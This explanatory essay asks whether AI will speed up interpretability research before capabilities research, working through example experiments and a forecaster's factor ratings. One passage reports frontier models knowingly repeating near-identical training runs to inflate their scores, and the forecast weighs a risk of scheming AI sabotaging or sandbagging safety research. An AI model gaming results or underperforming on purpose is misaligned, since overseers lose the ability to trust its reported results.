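# Is interpretability research easier for AI to automate than capabilities research?

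## What is being compared, and why does the order of automation matter?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. They produce their outputs through long chains of arithmetic that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of text, rather than setting each weight by hand. Nobody knows in advance what the finished network will have learned or how it will arrive at its answers.

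Interpretability research explains a trained model's behaviour from its internal activations and weights. Capabilities research makes models perform better or cost less. Researchers in both fields already use AI, and many expect to hand over far more of their work to research agents, AI systems that plan, code, run and interpret experiments over many steps. Some expect interpretability to benefit early enough for people to understand powerful models before relying on them. Whether that happens depends on how quickly capabilities research advances in the meantime.

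### An ordinary interpretability project

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas will answer Austin. It might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital, but the answer is the same either way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei reports that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he heads, found the two-step route inside a model, where a representation of Dallas activates one of Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin.

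To find this sort of thing, researchers start by recording activations, the numbers a model computes on its way from input to output. (The weights stay fixed once training ends; the activations change with every input.) Reading them one at a time rarely helps, because most single units respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. So researchers train a second, much smaller network, a sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations h, rewrites it as a longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard training objective, which the autoencoder tries to make as small as possible:

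loss = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

D is the decoder that rebuilds the activations, so the first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second term grows with the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets its weight. Minimising both terms together leads many entries of z to represent one recognisable concept each. Researchers call these features. Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

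No team can label 30 million features by hand, and AI models have done much of the labeling since 2023. One model reads passages where a feature is strongly active and writes a description of the feature, such as "Python code that reads and writes files". Another model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

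A good label still leaves open whether the feature does anything. Activation patching tests that. Suppose a researcher runs the same question about Oakland, records the activations, and copies one of them into the run about Dallas. Let M measure how strongly the model prefers "Austin" to "Sacramento". Then the effect of the patch is

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

and a large effect means that this part of the model carried information about the state. Steering is cruder and often quicker: the researcher adds a direction to the activations and watches what the model writes. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in this way, and the model began to bring up the bridge in conversations that had nothing to do with it. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a success. The added direction may disturb several features at once, or reach the right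 behaviour by an unintended path, so steering gives evidence of influence and leaves the mechanism open.

An interpretability project typically produces an explanation consisting of a diagram of features, some measured effects, and a paragraph about what the model is doing. Someone then has to decide whether to believe that explanation.

### An ordinary capabilities project

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A run ends when the model predicts unseen web text with a loss of 3.28 (lower is better). METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the contest's whole history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

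A contributor edits the training code, starts a run and measures how long it takes. One record came from switching to a newly released software library for attention, the part of a model that moves information between words, which gave a 30% speed-up. Another contributor invented an optimiser called Muon, a new rule for using errors to update the model's weights, which the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. But by METR's count, most of the gain came from techniques that contributors took straight from papers and libraries. These made training 6.7 times faster, and ideas developed in the contest made it a further 1.6 times faster.

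A training-speed record is easy to check by comparing the run's time with the old one. The record doesn't show whether the same trick would help a model a thousand times larger, and METR lists this among the reasons for caution.

The speedrun covers one small part of capabilities research, mostly the algorithms for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Capabilities research also includes post-training, which makes the model useful by training it further on worked examples and with rewards for good answers. Data researchers collect, filter and increasingly generate the material that models learn from. Agent software gives a finished model tools, memory and instructions so that it can complete long tasks. Efficiency work reduces the computing power needed to train or run a model.

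This division is rough. The research group Epoch AI considered sorting its list of research tasks by stage of model development but decided against it. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that some tasks, such as writing experiment code, occur at every stage, and others fit none of the stages. The five areas are still worth separating because AI may speed them up at quite different times.

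The line between interpretability and capabilities research is also blurred. In distillation, a developer trains a small, cheap model to imitate a large one. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a statement of aims from the interpretability company Goodfire, includes more efficient distillation that keeps only the behaviours a developer wants. This would be both interpretability and capabilities research, because researchers would have to understand the large model's insides to produce the cheaper one. Other work changes the training itself. Barez and colleagues describe models trained with most weights forced to zero, which makes the internal mechanisms smaller and easier to read but worsens performance and requires a good deal of extra computing power.

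### Automating a task, a project and a field

"AI will automate interpretability" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Automating research can mean that AI does particular tasks. Epoch AI split the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a human drives and reviews everything. At 5, AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Tasks within a single project can have very different ratings. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who thought writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate than choosing a research direction or working out what results mean. Their guesses about pace are from August 2024 and now out of date,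 but the distinction between kinds of task is still useful. It suggests that interpretability may be hard to automate, because working out what the results mean is most of its purpose.

Automating research can also mean that an agent carries a whole project from a question to a finding that other people can use. This takes more than completing each task, because someone has to trust the result. In a talk called *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan said that by 2025 agents could run the experiments, and the bottleneck had moved to reviewing and trusting what they produced. In response, his group built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to check an interpretability agent's plan, code and finding. If Tan is right that automation will not advance interpretability until evaluation is partly automated too, a field can automate many experiments without automating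 many whole projects.

Or it can mean that the field itself moves faster. The speed-up is the factor by which AI help shortens the calendar time a field needs for a given amount of progress. This factor can be much smaller than the share of tasks automated would suggest. If AI does the work that used to fill half of a researcher's hours, and the other half takes as long as before, the work finishes at most twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly. Owen adds that shortages of computing power, and diminishing returns from doing more of the same tasks, could hold a project back further.

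Even if AI can automate whole research projects, the field may not speed up to the same degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether six years' worth of AI progress (as much as from 2018 to 2024) could happen in two years within the next few years. Forecasters put the chance at 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. The estimate may be too low, but it shows that forecasters treat automating projects and tripling the field's speed as separate questions.

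Measurement is also hard. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so timing one task with and without AI no longer shows how much more they get done. Hardly anyone has measured the two fields against each other. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not capture whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety progress, and they propose metrics to fill this gap.

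### The claim and the objection

Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" to mean the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and they think it may widen as models grow. Amodei would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, such AI would arrive before interpretability could reliably diagnose its problems, unless something speeds up interpretability research.

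Automation might let interpretability research catch up with the models it has to explain. The argument is roughly that interpretability is one of the first fields AI can automate, and that thousands of agents could then work on it. Its experiments happen entirely on a computer, and every number inside the model can be inspected and changed. Many experiments are quick, and a single patch takes little more than running the model again. Some results come with a score, such as the correlation used to grade a feature's label. An agent can therefore try many ideas and keep the ones that work.

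The features listed above that make interpretability easy to automate also seem to hold for capabilities research, at least for work like the speedrun. The speedrun happens entirely on a computer, a run takes under two minutes, and its score is the measured time, which is less disputable than a label's correlation. An agent that can write the code for a patching experiment, run it and learn from the outcome can presumably do the same with a training script.

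Someone who raises this objection can accept that AI will automate interpretability, but doubts that interpretability will catch up with capabilities research. To catch up, it needs a period in which AI speeds it up substantially before speeding up capabilities research as much. A defender of the claim therefore has to identify either a feature that interpretability has and capabilities research lacks, or a constraint that slows only capabilities research. The obvious candidate for such a constraint is a shortage of computing power for large training runs.

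### Two ways the 2030s could begin

Two imagined futures show how much depends on the order of automation. Both concern alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, which includes interpretability.

In one scenario, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, and models improve about as much in one year as they did between 2015 and 2025. Agents help alignment research much less, because it turns out to need new concepts and its experiments give less clear results. Alignment research doesn't get a large speed-up until 2032. By then, two years of capabilities research have produced what would have taken twenty at the old pace, and alignment researchers have to start their faster work on the resulting models.

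In the other future, AI speeds up safety research first. By 2030 AI can contribute to many kinds of research, and that year it helps to solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability. The same help is available for capabilities research, but progress there depends mostly on ever larger amounts of computing power, so extra labour does little to speed it up. When AI begins to accelerate capabilities research in 2032, the safety problems that would have mattered most already have solutions.

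The second future is clearly safer, but it assumes that interpretability results from 2030 will still hold for the models of 2032. Barez and colleagues find that similar features and circuits recur across models, but the evidence that different models converge on the same internal representations is weaker, and even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another. Methods probably transfer better than findings, since a researcher can train a new sparse autoencoder on each new model, though this takes more compute. The second future also assumes that interpretability results won't help capabilities research much, and the distillation example suggests that some of them would help it directly.

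Neither field has to be automated clearly before the other. If the objection is right about the shared features, and nothing holds capabilities research back, both fields will most likely speed up at around the same time.

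## Which features make interpretability automatable, and does capabilities research share them?

The case for automating interpretability early rests on six features. A model is digital, and researchers can read all of its internals and repeat its runs exactly. Experiments on it need few resources, show cause and effect, and give fast results, often with a score.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, made most of these points in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay on why his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons, and soon loses access to them because probes come out and animals die. Olah can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs, and return to the same neurons a year later. Neuroscientists have also put great effort into mapping which neurons connect to which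 (the connectome), but even a complete map wouldn't show how strong each connection is. In an artificial network, those strengths are the weights, which researchers can read directly from a file.

Olah can also change any part of a network, whether by silencing a neuron, forcing it to a chosen value or editing a single connection. He can start from an image of random noise and adjust it until a particular neuron fires strongly. Whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire, which helps to distinguish a neuron that detects dog heads from one that detects only their ears. And since a network is a file, two laboratories can study the same one. For example, Olah and his collaborators all knew that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1, an image model, detects cars.

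In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms, a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, so an AI agent can run them without physical laboratory work. It can test many of the field's claims causally, for instance by ablation, which means removing part of the model and seeing what changes. Software toolkits for these experiments already exist, so the agent doesn't have to build its own. Tan says that an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code will look for a circuit, a group of components that together produce some behaviour, when asked.

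Quintin Pope's late-2021 essay *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* includes a thought experiment in which an alien gives researchers a few decades to study a collection of AIs, some about as smart as a rat and some as smart as a person. The researchers have only 1960s technology, and they can't copy, pause or rerun an AI. To see anything inside one, they have to open the hardware and insert at most ten electrodes, each much larger than the circuits around it. Pope asks whether they would find the place that carries an AI's reward signal, in roughly the same spot in every AI, and be able to switch it on with an electric current.

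The alien's AIs are brains, and James Olds and Peter Milner found such regions in rats in 1953. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans ten years later. Language model researchers today face almost none of these constraints, so it seems reasonable to expect much more. Pope goes further and argues that engineers could build powerful networks that are far easier to interpret, because brains are this accessible even though evolution never selected them for it.

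### The first automated systems

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Others later applied the same method, describing activations and then predicting them from the description, to features. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and most of the neurons they described weren't very interesting. The system only labelled neurons and didn't test how they affect the rest of the model.

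OpenAI found it promising that stronger models wrote better explanations, because the method would then improve along with AI. This helps automate interpretability, but it doesn't obviously give interpretability a head start over capabilities research, because capabilities research produces the stronger models.

Researchers at MIT then built agents that designed their own tests. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) gives the example of an agent that found an artificial neuron responding strongly to "car" and then tried planes and boats. The team also tested the agents on functions whose correct descriptions it already knew, and the agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. A successor, MAIA, worked on image models. *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* (MIT CSAIL) describes an experiment in which MAIA considered whether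 a neuron was responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the activation rose. It sometimes wrongly confirmed its first guess or drew a conclusion from too little evidence.

### Easier than what?

Olah compares interpretability with neuroscience, and Pope compares it with the brain research of the 1960s. MIT CSAIL introduces MAIA by pointing out how invasive the same experiment would be in a human brain. These comparisons are fair, and they give good reason to think that AI will automate interpretability before neuroscience or most laboratory biology. But they don't show that AI will automate interpretability before capabilities research, because that would require comparing those two fields directly.

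*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues in detail that AI will automate interpretability research, perhaps between 2027 and 2030, because a computer can verify progress in it. The essay contrasts interpretability with other alignment research, such as defining what it would mean for an AI to accept correction, where nobody can write down a score in advance. It likens interpretability to RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, much of which is ordinary capabilities work, like making training code run faster. A footnote adds that the interpretability problems would take 100 to 10,000 times as long as the RE-Bench ones. So even on this optimistic account, AI would be able to do some capabilities tasks well before it could do open-ended interpretability.

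This doesn't make Olah or Pope wrong, because neither tried to show that interpretability would be automated before capabilities research. But it is a mistake to use their lists of advantages to argue for that without checking whether capabilities research has the same ones.

Capabilities research shares most of these features. It is just as digital, as the speedrun showed, and its interventions are also causal. An agent that changes one line of a training script, keeps everything else fixed and runs it again has done a controlled experiment, just as it would by patching an activation. In either field, agents can run many experiments at once if they have enough chips. Both fields also involve a lot of routine engineering, such as fixing crashes and plotting results, which a good coding agent can do equally well for either.

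Readable internals make interpretability research possible, but they don't make it easier to automate than capabilities research. Anyone who trains a model can also read its internals, but seldom has to. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents ran 1,197 trials on three small training tasks, with no human choosing the ideas or repairing failures, and improved the starting recipe on all three. The researchers concluded that this kind of loop works when the score comes from outside the agents' control, each trial uses limited resources, and results arrive soon enough to guide the next idea. None of these conditions requires looking inside the model.

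Willison (2026) describes a paper in which Rikiya Takehi and colleagues found that frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, can both interpret and modify a model's raw weights when given them as plain text. This skill might be useful in either interpretability or capabilities research.

Interpretability experiments are, however, easier to repeat exactly than capabilities experiments. A finished model gives the same activations for the same input every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Training runs start from random weights and process data in a random order, so two runs of the same script end with slightly different losses. In *GitSwarm* (2026), which reports on groups of research agents improving language-model training, changing only the random seed moved the loss by 0.010, about the size of several of the later improvements.

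Some arithmetic shows what this costs. Suppose that repeated runs of one setup scatter around their average with standard deviation σ, and that a change really does lower the loss by δ. After n runs with the change and n without it, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If the researcher wants the gain to be at least twice its standard error, then

n = 8(σ/δ)²

When the gain is as large as the scatter, that means eight runs of each version, which take 80 minutes on one chip at five minutes a run. When the gain is half the scatter, it means 32 runs of each version and more than five hours.

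An agent can also exploit random variation in results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two frontier models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new post-training technique. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. An agent can't do this by rerunning the same patch, but it can choose prompts that make its results look better. Training something, such as a sparse autoencoder, also brings the randomness back.

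### Two experiments side by side

Speed and scoring are harder to compare in the abstract, so it helps to follow one small experiment in each field.

The interpretability experiment uses GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, for a total of 144. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that it succeeds on roughly 80% of sentences like this. The aim is to find which heads are responsible for the correct answers.

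An agent can find out by activation patching. It writes 100 such prompts and pairs each with a comparison prompt in which Mary gives the drink, which makes the right answer "John". It runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the original once for each head, replacing that head's output with its output from the comparison run. A head's effect is the resulting drop in the model's preference for the original prompt's right answer, averaged over the 100 prompts.

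With 144 heads and 100 prompts, the agent needs 14,400 patched forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output). Each pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and these prompts are about 15 tokens long. The total is around 54 trillion operations, which a modern chip can do in a few seconds.

Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a faster method, which estimates the effect of every patch on a prompt from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates how small changes inside the model would change its output. For 100 prompts, the method takes 300 passes instead of 14,400. Its estimates are decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but poor for larger ones. Such shortcuts matter more in large models, where a long prompt can involve billions of neuron activations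 and running every patch takes a lot of compute.

The capabilities experiment comes from Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026). Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, gave a coding agent a small language model to train on a single chip. The agent may edit one file, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. Say it raises the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. It trains for exactly five minutes and then measures how well the model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

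bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens. The agent keeps an edit if the number goes down and discards it otherwise. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night.

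*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the system overnight on a model trained on company data and got a 19% improvement from 37 experiments.

Some critics told Karpathy that this was little more than AutoML, a family of older methods that search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older searches were far weaker, because they had no language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. He is probably right. But AutoML still matters for the order of automation, because companies such as Google and Microsoft had already used it for years. Parts of capabilities research were partly automated long before researchers used GPT-4 to label neurons.

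Both experiments are quick, the patching one more so, but they leave the agent with different kinds of results. Autoresearch gives it one number, bits per byte, and a single line of code is enough to determine what to do next. Lowering that number isn't quite the goal, since people care more about whether a model is useful, but a model that predicts text better after the same five minutes of training is better in a fairly plain sense.

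The patching agent has a 12-by-12 map of effects. A large value means the head carried information that differs between the two prompts, but the map doesn't show what that information is. It also misses anything the prompts have in common. Nanda stresses in *How to think about activation patching* that a model uses many circuits at once on any input. Here, both sentences need a name at the end, so a head that detects that a name should come next will produce the same output in both runs, and patching it will change nothing.

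The direction of the patch also matters. If the right answer needs two heads working together, breaking either one in the normal run spoils the answer, so both show up on the map. If the agent instead restores one head at a time in the comparison run, neither shows up, because one alone isn't enough. When either head can produce the answer by itself, the results are reversed, and only the restoring experiment finds them. A careful agent therefore makes both maps and has to explain why they differ.

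Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this work in full on GPT-2 small. Their explanation covers 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, for example, and others suppress the name that has already appeared twice. The researchers had to combine several kinds of causal experiment to sort the heads into groups. They then checked the explanation against three numerical criteria, which supported it but also pointed to gaps. A tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for such experiments, presents a much faster and openly less rigorous way to get suggestive evidence for the same circuit. An agent can presumably reproduce the tutorial's results in minutes, but it's less clear how it would know that it had reached an explanation as full as Wang and colleagues'. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability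 Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 can describe this circuit from published work, so even a correct answer might come from memory.

Karpathy would probably say that interpretability just needs a metric of its own. He thinks that a swarm of agents can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", and this isn't limited to training. An agent could certainly lower a sparse autoencoder's loss this way, but whether such scores track real understanding is disputed.

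*Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a more ambitious score, which would reward an interpretability method for helping a separate agent predict a model's behaviour more accurately or with less computation. The tasks should take a lot of computation to solve by brute force but little to check. In one, the agent predicts which of several training examples would improve a model most. This is a good test of whether someone understands the model, but it's also a good way to choose training data, and a developer would want it for that reason alone. If automated interpretability depends on scores like this, some of its first successes may speed up capabilities research too.

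### Studying a finished model

The patching agent does have the large advantage of not having to train anything. It studies an existing model, so its measurements are true of that model. The autoresearch agent tunes a small model because small models take less compute to train, but the developers who would use its discoveries want to train large ones, so each discovery still has to be shown to work on large models.

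Improvements found on small models often carry over to larger ones. Karpathy's agent found its 20 changes on a 12-layer model, and *Karpathy agent portends AI final boss battle* reports that he then applied them to a 24-layer model, which trained 11% faster. The 24-layer model is still small, but Karpathy expects big laboratories to do the same thing in stages, with agents tuning small models and moving the best ideas to larger and larger ones.

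However, promoted ideas don't always help the larger model. In *GitSwarm*, 15 of the 17 ideas that the agents promoted from a small test model to the full-sized one helped during the first 72 hours. When the researchers extended the run, only one of eight did, and several ideas that had helped the small model hurt the large one. The agents had probably used up the large, robust gains by then and were choosing among small ones, where luck plays a larger part. Some gains also disappeared when the agents combined them with the best model so far.

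An agent may not notice that its earlier results no longer hold. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed image classifiers, first with 5.8 million weights and then with 22 million. Removing mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two images, raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, but adding it raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.77 points. The larger model also had to recognise 100 kinds of image rather than ten, so size may not fully explain the difference. The agent carried its old settings over without comment, and a human had to tell it to recheck them.

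Testing every idea at full size would avoid the problem, but the fast loop depends on retries that take little time and compute. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) compares autoresearch's five-minute runs with the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights, where a single run takes several weeks. An agent that can try 100 ideas a night on the small model might test only a dozen a year on the large one, unless it has enough chips to run many at once.

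An interpretability agent can skip the step at which small-scale capabilities findings often fail, which is a solid argument for early automation. But the advantage is limited because interpretability researchers also favor small models, for the same reason capabilities researchers do. Much of their best-understood work concerns GPT-2 small, and a method that works there may do badly elsewhere. OpenAI found that its neuron explanations got worse as the models they explained got larger. The agent can run its patches directly on a large model, but it may not be able to make sense of the results.

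Some interpretability research also requires training models. Pope suggests retraining a language model repeatedly with different designs and measuring each time how completely researchers can suppress a particular fact by turning down the neurons that seem to hold it. Such a project would face the same noise and doubts about scale as autoresearch.

A good deal of capabilities research doesn't involve training a model. Someone who improves agent software leaves the model unchanged and reruns a set of test tasks to see whether the agent completes more of them. Someone who makes a finished model cheaper to run can measure the saving on that model. Both can work on their company's newest model, as an interpretability researcher can, and both get a numerical result.

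## How do the two fields compare when rated factor by factor?

Capabilities research shares most of the features that make interpretability look easy to automate, but not all of them to the same degree. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, one person's forecast posted on the Alignment Forum on 22 January 2026, tries to add up the differences. It ranks ten areas of AI research by how readily AI could speed them up. Five are safety areas, including interpretability, and five are capabilities areas: pre-training algorithms, post-training, data, agent software (which the forecast calls scaffolding) and efficiency.

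The forecaster predicts the order in which AI will make these areas ten times faster, but gives no dates. A tenfold speed-up doesn't require full automation, and the forecaster thinks the conclusions would be much the same for any speed-up between twofold and thirtyfold. The main conclusion is that most capabilities areas will reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. Interpretability is seventh of the ten areas in the predicted order.

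### The ratings

The ranking combines seven factors. Each area gets a rating from 1 to 10 on each factor, and a higher rating always means that AI can speed up the area more easily.

Task length measures the smallest pieces that the work can usefully be split into, and short pieces score well. Another factor is how much an area depends on routine engineering rather than new insight, since language models are better at routine engineering. Data availability is how many papers and how much open code an AI can learn from. Feedback quality is how easily researchers can tell success from failure. Clear feedback also lets developers train an AI on the work by rewarding success.

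On the compute factor, an area scores high if it is short of labour and low if it is short of computing power, because AI researchers supply labour. The forecaster adds that extra labour could help a field use its computing power better, so a shortage of computing power needn't cancel the benefit entirely. The scheming factor concerns the risk that AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims might sabotage the research or do it badly on purpose. Safety areas score very low here, since such systems would have more reason to undermine them. The last factor is how much AI companies want to automate the area.

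The forecaster rated the areas after skimming a sample of papers from each and reading AI-written reports on the researchers' daily work. For data availability, the forecaster also counted papers on Google Scholar, and for insight, had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate ten papers per area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then rated everything as well. The final figures are weighted averages, with five-eighths of the weight on the forecaster's judgement and three-eighths on the AI models'. The process took about a week.

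| Factor (weight) | Interpretability | Pre-training | Post-training | Data | Agent software | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length (1.0) | 7.62 | 3.12 | 5.00 | 6.12 | 7.50 | 6.12 |
| Engineering over insight (1.5) | 4.56 | 6.12 | 6.75 | 8.86 | 7.50 | 6.23 |
| Available data (0.2) | 4.88 | 7.75 | 7.00 | 6.38 | 5.88 | 7.00 |
| Quality of feedback (2.5) | 3.88 | 7.50 | 7.38 | 6.00 | 7.50 | 9.12 |
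| Labour over compute (2.5) | 7.88 | 2.12 | 4.38 | 3.88 | 6.62 | 5.25 |
| Low scheming risk (0.4) | 2.00 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Company incentive (0.5) | 3.88 | 9.38 | 9.38 | 9.00 | 8.75 | 9.12 |
| **Total** | **5.53** | **5.37** | **6.21** | **6.22** | **7.35** | **7.09** |

The total is a weighted average. Multiply each rating by its factor's weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights, which is 8.6. For interpretability this gives

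(1.0 × 7.62 + 1.5 × 4.56 + 0.2 × 4.88 + 2.5 × 3.88 + 2.5 × 7.88 + 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 3.88) / 8.6 = 47.58 / 8.6 = 5.53

Interpretability scores higher than only one of the five capabilities areas, pre-training, and only narrowly. The capabilities areas average 6.45, and the five safety areas average 5.21. Alignment theory, at 4.04, lowers the safety average, but even the highest-scoring safety area, tests for dangerous capabilities, is below the capabilities average at 5.93.

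### Where the gap comes from

The forecast doesn't include the calculations from here on. They use only its ratings and weights, so anyone can repeat them from the table.

Interpretability scores 0.92 points lower than the average capabilities area. Relative to that average, poor feedback lowers its score by 1.05 points and its modest need for computing power raises it by 1.00, so the two heaviest factors almost cancel. Reliance on insight lowers the score by another 0.44, scheming and company incentives by 0.31 each, and scarcer data by 0.04. Short tasks raise it by 0.24.

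This is a slightly different picture from the one the forecaster gives, in which feedback is where safety research lags furthest behind. That is true of safety research in general, but interpretability has a compensating advantage of nearly the same size. If either the advantage or the handicap is wrong, the ranking changes a good deal:

| Change to the forecast | Interpretability | Pre-training | Post-training | Data | Agent software | Efficiency |
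|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.53 | 5.37 | 6.21 | 6.22 | 7.35 | 7.09 |
| Drop the compute factor | 4.57 | 6.70 | 6.96 | 7.18 | 7.65 | 7.84 |
| Double the weight of compute | 6.06 | 4.64 | 5.80 | 5.69 | 7.18 | 6.67 |
| Drop the feedback factor | 6.21 | 4.50 | 5.73 | 6.31 | 7.29 | 6.25 |
| Raise interpretability's feedback to 7.5 | 6.58 | 5.37 | 6.21 | 6.22 | 7.35 | 7.09 |
| Drop the insight factor | 5.74 | 5.21 | 6.10 | 5.66 | 7.32 | 7.27 |
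| Drop the scheming factor | 5.70 | 5.19 | 6.17 | 6.08 | 7.27 | 6.99 |
| Weight all factors equally | 4.96 | 6.43 | 6.70 | 7.03 | 7.54 | 7.41 |

Interpretability's rank depends on how much weight compute gets. Removing compute drops interpretability to last place, more than two points behind pre-training, while doubling compute's weight moves interpretability ahead of post-training and data. Cutting the weight only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.25, erases interpretability's narrow lead over pre-training. So someone who thinks that AI companies will have plenty of chips, or that clever agents can get by with small experiments, should expect interpretability to come last of the six.

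Feedback matters about as much. The five capabilities areas have an average feedback rating of 7.5. If interpretability had the same rating, its total would rise to 6.58 and put it third. A rating of about 6.2 would be enough to tie with post-training and data. Getting there from 3.88 would be a big improvement but not an unrealistic one, and researchers are working towards it by building better tests for explanations.

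The other changes matter less. The insight factor depends on AI remaining better at engineering than at having ideas, which may not last. Dropping it lifts interpretability one place, above data. Dropping the scheming factor leaves interpretability fifth, and the forecaster told a commenter that doing so wouldn't change the forecast's main conclusion.

However, the table does not rate interpretability above agent software or efficiency. Agent software scores well because it has good feedback and needs fairly little computing power. Even a perfect 10 for feedback would raise interpretability only to 7.31, just below agent software's 7.35. Compute would need about six times its present weight for interpretability to catch up. A head start over pre-training alone might not help much. If AI first speeds up research on agent software and efficiency tenfold, models will become cheaper and more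 capable even while a lack of chips delays progress in pre-training.

A weighted average may also be the wrong way to combine the factors, because an excellent rating on one can make up for a terrible rating on another. A severe shortage of chips, for example, might hold a field back however clear its feedback is. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the ratings instead of adding them, so very low ratings reduce the score more. With this method, interpretability scores 5.17 and pre-training 4.63, which widens interpretability's lead over pre-training, but the other four areas still score higher than both.

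### How far to trust the numbers

The forecaster is unsure of both the weights and the ratings, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The two decimal places come from averaging rough judgements, and don't show that the difference between a 7.38 and a 7.50 is meaningful. The AI models' ratings are only a weak check on the forecaster's, since models trained on much of the same writing may repeat its common opinions.

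The forecaster also interviewed one researcher as a pilot for a better study. One lesson was to avoid abstract scales, such as rating data availability from 1 to 10, and to ask instead about tasks from the last month or how much faster a certain tool would make the researcher. The advice is sensible, but it is also a reason to trust the forecast less, because the forecast consists entirely of such ratings.

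The ratings leave out four factors that the forecaster lists: how easily researchers can split work among many agents, where humans would hold up the process, what partial automation would do, and whether researchers would move to other areas as AI took over their tasks. Splitting up the work may favour interpretability, because thousands of agents could examine different features of the same model at once, but the small training runs described in the previous section are also easy to run in parallel.

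The ratings could also change as AI improves. One commenter on the forecast pointed out that capabilities researchers usually need to measure how capable a model is, which gets slower as models improve. If a model can do most tasks that take a week, testing it properly means giving it tasks that take at least that long. Researchers would have to speed up the tests or find a quicker substitute. Pre-training already has one, the loss, and someone who only makes a model cheaper doesn't have to measure its capabilities again. But feedback in post-training, data and agent software could get worse. Post-training's feedback rating would only have to fall from 7.38 to about 5 for interpretability to catch up with post-training. Agent software's would have to fall to about 1.3 for interpretability to catch up with agent software.

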